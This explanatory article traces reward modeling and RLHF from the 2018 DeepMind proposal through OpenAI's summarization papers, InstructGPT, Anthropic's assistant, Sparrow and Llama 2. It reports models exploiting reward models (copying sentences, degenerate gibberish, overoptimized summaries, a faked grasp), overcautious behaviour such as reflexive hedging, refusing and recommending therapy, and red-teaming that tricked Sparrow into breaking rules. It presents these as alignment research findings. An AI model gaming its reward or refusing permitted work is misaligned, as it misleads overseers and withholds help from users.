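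NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of problems that are quick to solve. Most computer scientists believe that the two differ, and Leike and colleagues took this as support for the assumption that evaluating a result is easier than producing it. The support is limited because problems in NP are easy to check by definition, so the theory cannot show how many real tasks are like that.

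With one level of recursion, the formula becomes

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

Leike explained this in the comments on Vika's post. One agent proposes a plan x, a helper replies with the largest weakness y it can find, and the user decides whether the plan is still good enough. If the helper always finds the worst weakness, the user has to consider only that one, because a plan that is good enough despite its worst weakness is good enough despite every weakness, as ∀y ("for every y") requires. If the user cannot judge the weakness either, another agent can look for a flaw in the helper's criticism, which adds another quantifier to the formula.

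The analogy comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*. They compared imitation to P, learning from a human judge to NP, and debates with more rounds to larger complexity classes. Leike and colleagues added that almost any formal statement mathematicians care about needs only a finite number of alternating quantifiers, so recursive reward modeling might cover a very broad range of tasks. But Irving and colleagues stressed that these were only analogies. In the forum discussion, Christiano called the comparison loose because training does not really find the best answer at each step. For example, if the helper misses a fatal weakness in a plan, the user approves a bad plan.

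The induction has the same weak point. Real agents are aligned only approximately, so a small error in one helper may cause a larger error in the agent it helps to train. Suppose each level multiplies the error it inherits by a and adds b of its own:

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + b$$

If the recursion starts with no error, and each level multiplies the error from the level below by a fixed factor and adds 2 percentage points of its own, the error at the tenth level is about 4 points for a factor of 0.5, 20 points for a factor of 1, and 52 points for a factor of 1.2. The recursion can continue safely only if each level reduces the error from the level below. Leike and colleagues suggested using several agents in parallel, or training agents to look for mistakes, but left open whether errors would accumulate.

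A year later, in the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike said that the team had done little work on this question and that the recursion was still only an idea. A good test needed a task that people could not judge alone but that the agents of the time could do, and few such tasks existed. Researchers later made serious attempts with language models. The error question is still open. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a discouraging result from 2025, in which Engels and colleagues tested nested oversight in four games and found that it succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike wrote that no one yet knows how to align models whose actions people cannot understand.

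Even perfect evaluation might not be enough, because an agent could earn high rewards throughout training while pursuing some other goal that happens to fit those rewards. In the 2019 interview, Leike called this an open question. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, separates inner alignment, which means preventing deceptive or disastrous behaviour in the trained networks themselves, from outer alignment, which here means getting an accurate reward model.

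### Five challenges and their remedies

Leike and colleagues listed five challenges, any of which might prevent reward modeling from scaling, and ten approaches that might help.

| Challenge | What could go wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | An accurate reward model needs more judgements than anyone can afford | Existing text and video; feedback in natural language; asking about cases where the model is uncertain |
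| Feedback distribution | The reward model is wrong about situations unlike those in its training data | Feedback throughout training; uncertainty estimates; networks built to generalise better |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits a mistake in the reward model or tampers with the reward process | Feedback throughout training; feedback on hypothetical situations; a deliberate search for loopholes |
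| Unacceptable outcomes | A single mistake is too costly to learn from by trial and error | Feedback on hypothetical situations; planning ahead; hard limits on actions |
| Reward–result gap | The reward is right, but the agent does not learn the behaviour it calls for | Training on difficult cases; uncertainty estimates; networks built to generalise better |

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" describes agents exploiting mistakes in the reward model as possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. Atari experiments with frozen reward models had already shown how this happens, and continued feedback had prevented it there. But feedback on what an agent has already done comes too late if one action can injure somebody. In such cases the user would have to judge events before they happen, perhaps from descriptions in words, since a network would struggle to generate convincing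 videos of situations it had never seen. The researchers also preferred blocking a dangerous action to penalising it, because an agent may accept a penalty now for a larger reward later.

Users would also need evidence that the remedies had worked. Leike and colleagues discussed testing, methods for interpreting networks, and mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour. They also suggested splitting the policy in two, so that one part writes a plan that a person can read and approve before the other carries it out.

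### Passages that read differently after language models

Three passages anticipate something like language models. In one, about the amount of feedback, Leike and colleagues wrote that alignment might be easier with agents that had already learned a wide range of real-world tasks. Such agents might have learned concepts like fairness, cooperation and what other people are thinking, and the user could explain a goal in those terms without teaching everything from scratch.

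The 2018 proposal also noted that existing prose and video contain a lot of information about human intentions, and that a network could learn from them without labels through unsupervised pretraining. The alternative was to pay people for annotations, at an estimated cost of about $50 million for the 500,000 hours of feature-length films in the Internet Movie Database.

The third passage is about language. Users could state a goal as a written instruction and give feedback in words. A reward model that represents situations in language might also generalise better and be easier to interpret.

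The proposal centres on reinforcement learning and mentions pretraining only briefly, in one of its ten approaches, so it did not forecast the shift to language models. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike recalled that general AI had once seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would know little about human values. Language models start with much of that knowledge.

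Leike and colleagues' judgement that imitation learning was unlikely to compete with other methods in the longer term has held up less well. They doubted it because expert demonstrations are expensive, people's actions reveal little of their thinking, and even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source. But pretraining on text is a form of imitation, and developers build today's assistants on it. The text already existed, and it often spells out the writers' thinking. The judgement can still be defended, since it concerned imitation alone and developers add reinforcement learning after pretraining. Leike and colleagues also allowed that agents trained by imitation might serve as research assistants and help scale up other alignment work.

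### The claims to check

Much of the proposal can be restated as claims that later evidence could support or undermine:

1. A reward model can learn what users intend accurately enough to train an agent on it.
2. For many tasks that people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it.
3. Agents trained on people's judgements can therefore outperform the people who judge them.
4. The necessary amount of human feedback is affordable, even for complex tasks.
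5. Agents that already have broad knowledge of the world need less feedback to learn what a user wants.
6. Feedback in natural language helps a reward model to generalise and makes it easier to understand.
7. Better reward models and continued feedback can keep agents from exploiting the reward in practice.
8. A sufficiently accurate reward model removes the off-switch, side-effect and similar problems together, with no special remedy for each.
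9. Aligned agents need not cost more or perform worse than agents trained in other ways.
10. Imitation learning alone will not stay competitive in the longer term.
11. Agents trained on narrower tasks can help people evaluate work that they could not judge unaided.
12. Training can keep errors from growing as one agent helps to train the next.
13. The method continues to work for agents with superhuman performance in a wide range of domains.

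Leike and colleagues presented these claims as unproven. They offered the paper as a set of research questions whose answers would show whether reward modeling can scale, and warned readers not to take it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

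## The move to text with summarization, 2019–2020

When the DeepMind proposal appeared in late 2018, a team at OpenAI was already applying reward modeling to language models. The team's two papers, from 2019 and 2020, established the basic method that companies later used for chat assistants. The models were tiny by current standards, so their scores don't indicate how well language models write today.

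### How OpenAI came to language models

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, recalled in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that most machine-learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on human judgements was too expensive to be practical, so they were not interested in its deeper problems. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would start on those problems.

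Moving to text took longer than Christiano expected. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford built a prototype with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and a prototype of iterated amplification around the end of that year. Both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

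Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was even more convinced than Christiano that language models were the most important place to study alignment. He planned to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he started a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019. OpenAI was still developing GPT-2, the model the team used, so the team had to build much of its own infrastructure. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, the lead author of the DeepMind proposal, took over the team.

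### Scoring a whole answer

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters in four steps:

1. The language model writes four answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the best. Offering four instead of two makes better use of the time that the person spends reading the prompt.
2. The researchers build the reward model from a copy of the language model, replacing its last layer with a score head, a new layer that starts from random weights and outputs one number. They train it on the choices people made.
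3. Another copy of the language model becomes the policy. It writes answers to new prompts, and the reward model gives each finished answer a single score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely, in small steps. The policy wrote two million answers in the course of training.

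With four options, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{the judge picks } b) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

where x is the prompt, the four y's are the answers and r is the score.

### The KL penalty

The policy does not train on the score alone. Ziegler and colleagues borrowed a correction from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others on generating music and dialogue:

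$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the model gave it before reinforcement learning. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from that reference model.

Suppose there are two summaries of the same post and β is 0.05. Summary A scores 2.0, and the policy is exactly as likely to write it as the reference model is. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so A's score stays at 2.0. Summary B scores 2.5, but the policy is 1.2 million times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The natural logarithm of 1.2 million is 14, so the penalty is 0.05 × 14 = 0.7, which reduces B's score to 1.8. Training therefore favours A. With β at 0.01, the penalty would be only 0.14, and training would favour B, with a score of 2.36. In a summary of 40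 tokens, a factor of 1.2 million means that each token is on average about 1.4 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the penalty its name. The example is realistic, since in the main runs of 2020 β was 0.05 and the divergence ended at 14 for the larger model and 18 for the smaller one. The average penalty was therefore 0.7 to 0.9 points. By the Bradley–Terry formula, judges would prefer a summary with a 0.7-point lead about two times in three.

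Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from writing the same thing every time, and it keeps the answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In tasks where they had asked people to judge only style, it also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they trained without the penalty, using a classifier of product reviews as the reward, the policy responded to every prompt with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily", which the classifier rated 99.97 percent positive.

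For a known reward, they could work out the best possible policy:

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero however high its score, so this kind of training can only shift probability among answers the language model can already produce.

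### The summarizer that learned to copy

Two of the four tasks in the 2019 paper were about style. The model wrote 24-token continuations of passages from novels, and judges picked the happiest or the most vividly descriptive one, depending on the task. After only 5,000 choices per task, judges preferred the tuned model to the original 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement. On the happiness task, judges also preferred the tuned model to a policy trained on the review classifier 77 percent of the time.

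The other two tasks were to summarize news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, with 60,000 choices for each task. The judges preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of Reddit posts and 84 percent of news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy sentences from the text. The table combines figures from the paper and from OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). The researchers checked accuracy themselves, on 30 summaries of each kind.

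| Training | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of human summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitation, then human feedback | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Accuracy can explain only part of the judges' preference for copied text. The instructions told judges to mark down inaccuracy and did not mention copying. Sentences lifted from an article are usually true, while the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged sentences wrongly. But judges also preferred the first three sentences of a text to a human summary of it, 97 percent of the time on Reddit, even though the researchers found the human summaries accurate and better at giving the overall message. OpenAI concluded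 that the judges wanted to work quickly and had settled on the shortcut of choosing summaries that copied.

Agreement rates fit this explanation. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same option out of four 61 percent of the time, two judges 46 percent, and a researcher and a judge only 38 percent. The sample was small, but it suggests that the judges shared a standard that the researchers did not. The reward model had learned the judges' preferences and the policy had learned to satisfy them, as in 2017, when a simulated hand learned to appear to grasp an object. Testing the policy with the same pool of judges could not reveal the problem, because those judges liked its summaries.

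A stranger failure occurred when Ziegler and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the reward while changing their code. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model still wrote natural English while being trained to produce the lowest-rated content. The instructions told judges to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even for innocent prompts. The KL penalty had kept the text fluent, as intended, but only the reward determines whether the text is good. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only when training had finished. They suggested giving every judge a way to halt training, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to stop a production line.

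### Better judges and larger models

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues tried to improve the quality of the human comparisons. They hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour rather than per comparison, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the least reliable. Before seeing the original post, each contractor wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. On a test set of pairs, contractors agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

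The team used 123,169 Reddit posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships, and collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and the same design as GPT-3. The team first trained each model to imitate the summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The resulting model was the starting point for both the policy and the reward model, and the reference in the KL penalty.

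OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reports that judges preferred the small model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. The 6.7-billion-parameter model reached 70 percent, or 65 percent after a correction for length, since judges tended to prefer longer summaries and the models had learned to write up to the limit. The reward model favored length more than people did. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three quarters of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two thirds of the time. That model was better at detecting changes of meaning, and scored the original above a version with the people's roles swapped 97 percent of the time.

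These results do not show that a model can outperform its judges, which was a hope of the 2018 proposal, because the judges had not written the summaries the model beat. They also do not settle whether comparisons are better than imitation, because the imitating models were trained on summaries written by Reddit users. Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of hours of contractors' time on comparisons, and could not afford to have the contractors write an equal amount of good summaries for a model to imitate. In 2023, Christiano doubted that RLHF had a large advantage, writing that imitation worked nearly as well for commercial purposes at the time.

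The test on news articles, for which none of the Reddit-trained models had further training, is more informative. On a scale from 1 to 7, judges gave the larger model trained on feedback an average of 5.25, against 4.41 for the same model trained only by imitation and 4.60 for the pretrained model with a few example summaries in its prompt. So imitating Reddit users had, if anything, made the model slightly worse at summarizing news, while feedback on Reddit posts had made it better. A model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries scored 5.40, with summaries about 70 percent longer than those of the feedback-trained model. The human summaries were a weak standard, scoring 5.54 when copying the first three sentences of the article scored 6.23. This time the researchers checked a sample of the judgements and mostly agreed with them, because many of the human summaries left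 out a key point or added facts missing from the article.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried using the reward model without training the policy further. They sampled many summaries from the imitating model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. When average scores were equal, judges found these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the reward model, and that reinforcement learning mainly removed the need to generate hundreds of summaries to get one good one.

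### Optimizing the reward model harder

The team tested how far they could trust the reward model by training several policies on an earlier version of it, with smaller and smaller values of β. At first the summaries improved. Then judges liked them less, though the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the judges' preferences. At a KL divergence of 250, the policy summarized a post by a man asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The rest of the summary included profanity and a plea for help, and the policy used much the same words to summarize posts about broken fridges and secretive girlfriends.

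This is overoptimization, and later researchers measured how it depends on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. It also occurred with ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that is not learned and measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. Optimizing ROUGE stopped improving summaries sooner than optimizing the learned reward did, and at a much lower quality.

### What changed from 2017

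| | Games and robots, 2017 | Text, 2019 | Summaries, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | Two clips of one to two seconds | Four answers to one prompt | Two summaries of one post |
| Starting point | Random weights | Pretrained model | Pretrained model after imitation |
| Human judgements per task | 700 to 5,500 | 5,000 to 60,000 | 64,832 |
| When people gave them | Throughout training | Throughout training, or all before it | In large batches between training runs |
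| How researchers chose the questions | Disagreement among reward models | Samples from the model | Whatever seemed useful at the time |
| Main guard against exploiting the reward | New judgements | KL penalty, often with new judgements | KL penalty, with new batches |

In the games, collecting every comparison at the start had hurt performance more than any other change to the method. The evidence for text was mixed. When summarizers were trained on 60,000 human choices, judges preferred the one trained on continuous feedback to the one trained on feedback collected beforehand about 65 percent of the time, but the timing made no difference on the style tasks. Continuous collection was also hard to run. Answers had to come back within about half an hour, a bug in any part stopped everything, and the researchers often noticed bad judgements only after a run had ended. Ziegler and colleagues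 therefore recommended working in batches: collect judgements, train the reward model, freeze it, train the policy, then collect judgements of the new policy.

Freezing the reward model had ruined several of the Atari agents in 2018. It could work for text because the KL penalty kept the policy close to the answers people had judged, which earlier work had done by collecting new comparisons. The gymnastics summary shows what happened when the penalty was too weak.

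Choosing which comparisons to ask people about by how much reward models disagreed, which had helped little in games, also became less common. Ziegler and colleagues thought collecting labels in batches would suit such methods well, but Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for choosing which models' summaries to compare. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies a recent version of the method to language models. It puts many small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model and measures how much their scores differ, which takes far less compute than training several complete reward models.

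### The loss of the agent framing

The larger change was that the environment disappeared. A game responds to every move, so an agent's choices determine what it sees next. A summarizer reads a post, writes a summary and receives a score, and the next post comes from the dataset regardless of what it wrote. The sum of discounted rewards over time shrinks to

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

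where D is the collection of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, calls this kind of problem, with one choice and one reward per situation, a contextual bandit. PPO still treats each token as a separate step, but nothing from outside the model happens between one token and the next.

Moving to text made the method much easier to apply. Researchers didn't have to build a simulator, and a 48-token answer largely avoids the long delays between action and reward that make games hard. Judges could also see everything the model had done, whereas a two-second clip shows only part of a game.

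The move to summarization also removed most of what the 2018 proposal was about. The task involved no off switch, no surroundings that the model could damage and no unsupervised periods in which it could cheat, so it did not test the proposal's hope that one accurate reward model would take care of all these problems. Dozens of contractors, applying a standard that the researchers had written, replaced the single user. The reward model carried over, along with the problem of a policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

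### Why a pretrained starting point mattered

Agents starting from random weights had failed at Montezuma's Revenge because they never did anything worth comparing. The problem would be worse for a network that picks tokens at random, since it would almost never write a sentence. GPT-2 could already write readable English, so people could meaningfully compare even its first samples.

Pretraining helped the reward model just as much. A reward model built on GPT-2 already represented the meaning of a text, and earlier work at OpenAI had shown that pretrained language models could learn to recognise sentiment from very few labelled examples. This is probably why 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks. In the 2020 experiments, doubling the size of the pretrained network raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by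 about 1.1.

The KL penalty also depends on pretraining, because keeping the model close to the reference model only makes sense if the reference model is good. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert writes more generally that RLHF needs a strong starting point and cannot solve every problem alone.

The case for pretraining is strong but partly indirect. Neither OpenAI paper included a policy trained from random weights, and the failed prototype of 2017 is weak evidence because Christiano did not explain what was wrong with it. Pretraining also contributed to the news results. The models had learned to judge and write summaries only on Reddit, but their pretraining data had included plenty of news.

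## InstructGPT, ChatGPT and general adoption

After summarization, a single task with a fairly clear goal, OpenAI tried the method on whatever requests its customers typed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the resulting models, called InstructGPT, which were tuned versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike both worked on the project, and the team took its definition of alignment from the 2018 proposal.

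### The three stages

1. Contractors, whom the team called labellers, wrote example answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them (supervised fine-tuning).
2. Labellers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. PPO trained the imitating model to score well with the reward model, with a KL penalty.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What people added |
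|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | Example answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

InstructGPT was trained in the same steps as the 2020 summarizer, but on a wider range of prompts. Customers rarely gave plain GPT-3 an instruction, so labellers had to write the first prompts. Later, most prompts came from customers trying early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 4 percent asked for a summary. More than 96 percent were in English.

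Ranking collects comparisons quickly, since nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. But these pairs overlap, and when the researchers shuffled them together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by training on all the pairs from one ranking at once. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

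The team could have repeated the second and third stages indefinitely, with labellers ranking the newest policy's answers each time, but most of the comparisons came from models trained only by imitation. The continual collection of new judgements, which had been so important in the Atari experiments, had almost stopped.

### Who the labellers were

OpenAI hired about 40 labellers through Upwork and Scale AI. They had to pass a screening test that checked whether they noticed sensitive content and whether their rankings matched the researchers'. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 percent each), followed by American (17 percent).

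Labellers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test or produced any training data, agreed 77 percent of the time. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, so the training data rarely showed where people disagreed.

Labellers followed instructions from OpenAI's researchers and had to guess what unknown customers meant. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this process aligned the model to a specific group of people and not to "human values" in general.

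The labellers' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness to the user first during training to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in that evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues thought the model's greatest limitation might be that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm.

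### A small model beats a large one

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. GPT-3 was still a base model and often did not answer what customers asked, so labellers preferred the smaller model even though it did not know more.

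Comparing InstructGPT with a model trained only to imitate example answers is a fairer test of reward modeling. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to such a model of the same size 73 percent of the time. InstructGPT still had the advantage of more human data, because it was trained on rankings as well as example answers.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the particular labellers or prompts. The separate group of labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often, and so did labellers judging prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The team also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labellers they were trained on 72 percent of the time and those of the group left out 70 percent.

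On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. Without that request it produced no fewer, and when asked to be toxic it produced far more. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes probably came from the feedback. It was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain facts, and suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging in general.

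### The alignment tax

Reinforcement learning made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French to English. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and it makes a solution less "economical" in the terms of the 2018 proposal.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by continuing some pretraining during reinforcement learning. The policy then maximises

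$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

where R is the reward after the KL penalty, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and γ sets the weight of the second term. That term is higher when the model predicts ordinary text well, so the model can't improve its answers to customers by forgetting everything else. The researchers used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy wrote.

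This reduced the performance losses on every test, and the tuned model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. It still scored lower than GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Labellers liked its answers about as much as before.

A stronger KL penalty worked less well, lowering the reward considerably and never fully restoring the scores on SQuAD and DROP. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to customers' prompts, while the pretraining passages cover all kinds of text.

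Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2 percent of the 3,640 that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. This supports the 2018 hope that aligned systems need not cost much more than unaligned ones, at least for models of this kind and when alignment means only following instructions.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published its own version a month later. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to chat with a 52-billion-parameter model and choose between two replies at each turn. They started from a model trained to behave as if it always had a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, rather than one trained on example answers written by people.

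The crowdworkers made about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and another 44,000 for harmlessness. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more* harmful reply. About 20 people produced most of the early data. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing without checking whether their choices were good, and later found that the workers agreed with its researchers only about 63 percent of the time. The workers also seldom checked facts and often preferred answers with broken web links.

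In the last phase, about five weeks long, Anthropic trained a new reward model and policy roughly every week and had crowdworkers compare the new policy's replies. To test whether this helped, Bai and colleagues trained two models on the same number of comparisons. One used only comparisons of the original model's replies, and the other used an even mixture that included replies from later, better models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

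This is good evidence that newer comparisons are more useful than additional old ones, though the crowdworkers may have improved during the project. The finding also fits the Atari results. The weight on the KL penalty was so small (0.001) that Bai and colleagues thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

Using a single reward model to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness caused problems. Early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A policy can easily be harmless by refusing or deflecting. Because the crowdworkers had picked the worse reply, the data showed what to avoid but not how to answer a harmful request well. Using more helpfulness prompts in training partly solved the problem.

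Anthropic also found a different pattern of alignment tax. Small models lost a lot of ability, but without extra pretraining, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on most standard tests when the prompt had no examples, and did as well as before when it had them. The two companies used mostly different tests, so the results don't show whether OpenAI's tax came from its training method or from its choice of tests.

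### DeepMind's rules

DeepMind's assistant, Sparrow, had a separate reward model for bad behaviour. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice. They gave each rater one rule and asked them to trick the model into breaking it. A rule model then learned to estimate the probability that a conversation broke a given rule. An ordinary reward model learned from choices between replies, and the researchers trained the policy on the sum of the two scores.

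In experiments with parts of the system removed, training Sparrow on preferences alone produced replies that raters liked much more but that also broke more rules. Adding the rule model and more hostile conversations reduced violations. People who tried to make the final system break a rule succeeded 8 percent of the time.

Separate rules also made failures easier to find. Sparrow did not improve on stereotypes, insults, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect the raters' well-being, and many of the people choosing between replies had never seen the rules.

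Sparrow could search the web and show the rater a passage supporting its answer. Raters found such answers plausible and supported by the passage 78 percent of the time. This is a modest version of the 2018 idea that an explanation makes an answer easier to judge. But a passage can also mislead the rater. Sparrow often found convincing web pages to support medical advice it was not supposed to give.

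In 2022, reinforcement learning was not yet the obvious way to train a chat assistant. Google's LaMDA, from the same year, learned from human ratings of individual replies using only supervised training and ranking.

### ChatGPT and Llama 2

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and said it had trained the model by RLHF, using the same methods as InstructGPT with slight differences in how it collected the data. Millions of people were now using a model trained this way, but its popularity does not show how much of its quality came from reinforcement learning rather than pretraining.

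Meta then applied the method on a much larger scale and described it in detail. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of publicly downloadable models with up to 70 billion parameters, Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons, more than 250 times as many as an Atari agent needed in 2017. It stopped collecting human-written example answers at 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so Meta put more of its labelling effort into comparisons. This supports the 2018 argument that people can usefully judge work they could not easily improve on.

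Meta's researchers collected comparisons in weekly batches. They had found that a reward model quickly becomes less accurate when the policy's answers change, so they collected comparisons of the latest policy's answers before each new round of tuning. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. They used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

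Labellers also recorded how strong each preference was. On safety questions, the safety model picked the same answer as the labellers 94 percent of the time when they had called that answer significantly better. The figure fell to 55 percent, little better than guessing, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure.

Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat and added PPO only at the end. Up to the fourth version, it used a simpler method in which the model wrote many answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the one with the highest score. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and became worse at writing rhymes. Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from all earlier versions.

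Human evaluators preferred the largest model to ChatGPT on 36 percent of prompts and called a tie on 31.5 percent, which leaves ChatGPT ahead on about 32.5 percent. The prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the comparison tested conversation more than general ability.

### Who still uses human comparisons

The use of human judgement began to shrink soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic used AI feedback to train for harmlessness but still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness.

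In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who wrote the RLHF textbook, says InstructGPT's three stages were the standard recipe for a few years. He says much of the feedback now comes from AI models, and human preferences "haven't gone away" but get less of the industry's attention.

In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a November talk, Lambert (2026) still listed preference tuning as one of three main methods of post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining. The others were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Lambert said that either a reward model or a language model acting as judge may score the answers.

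The talk also cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026. This estimate covers every kind of reward, so it does not measure how much human feedback the two companies use. Lambert's overviews describe the field as a whole and do not show which of OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers still pay people to compare answers.

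Anthropic gave the size of every dataset in its 2022 paper, but its recent documents are much less specific. Anthropic writes on its Transparency Hub that Claude Opus 4.7 went through "substantial post-training" to align it with the values in Claude's constitution, a document about how the model should behave. "Substantial post-training" could refer to human comparisons, AI feedback or both.

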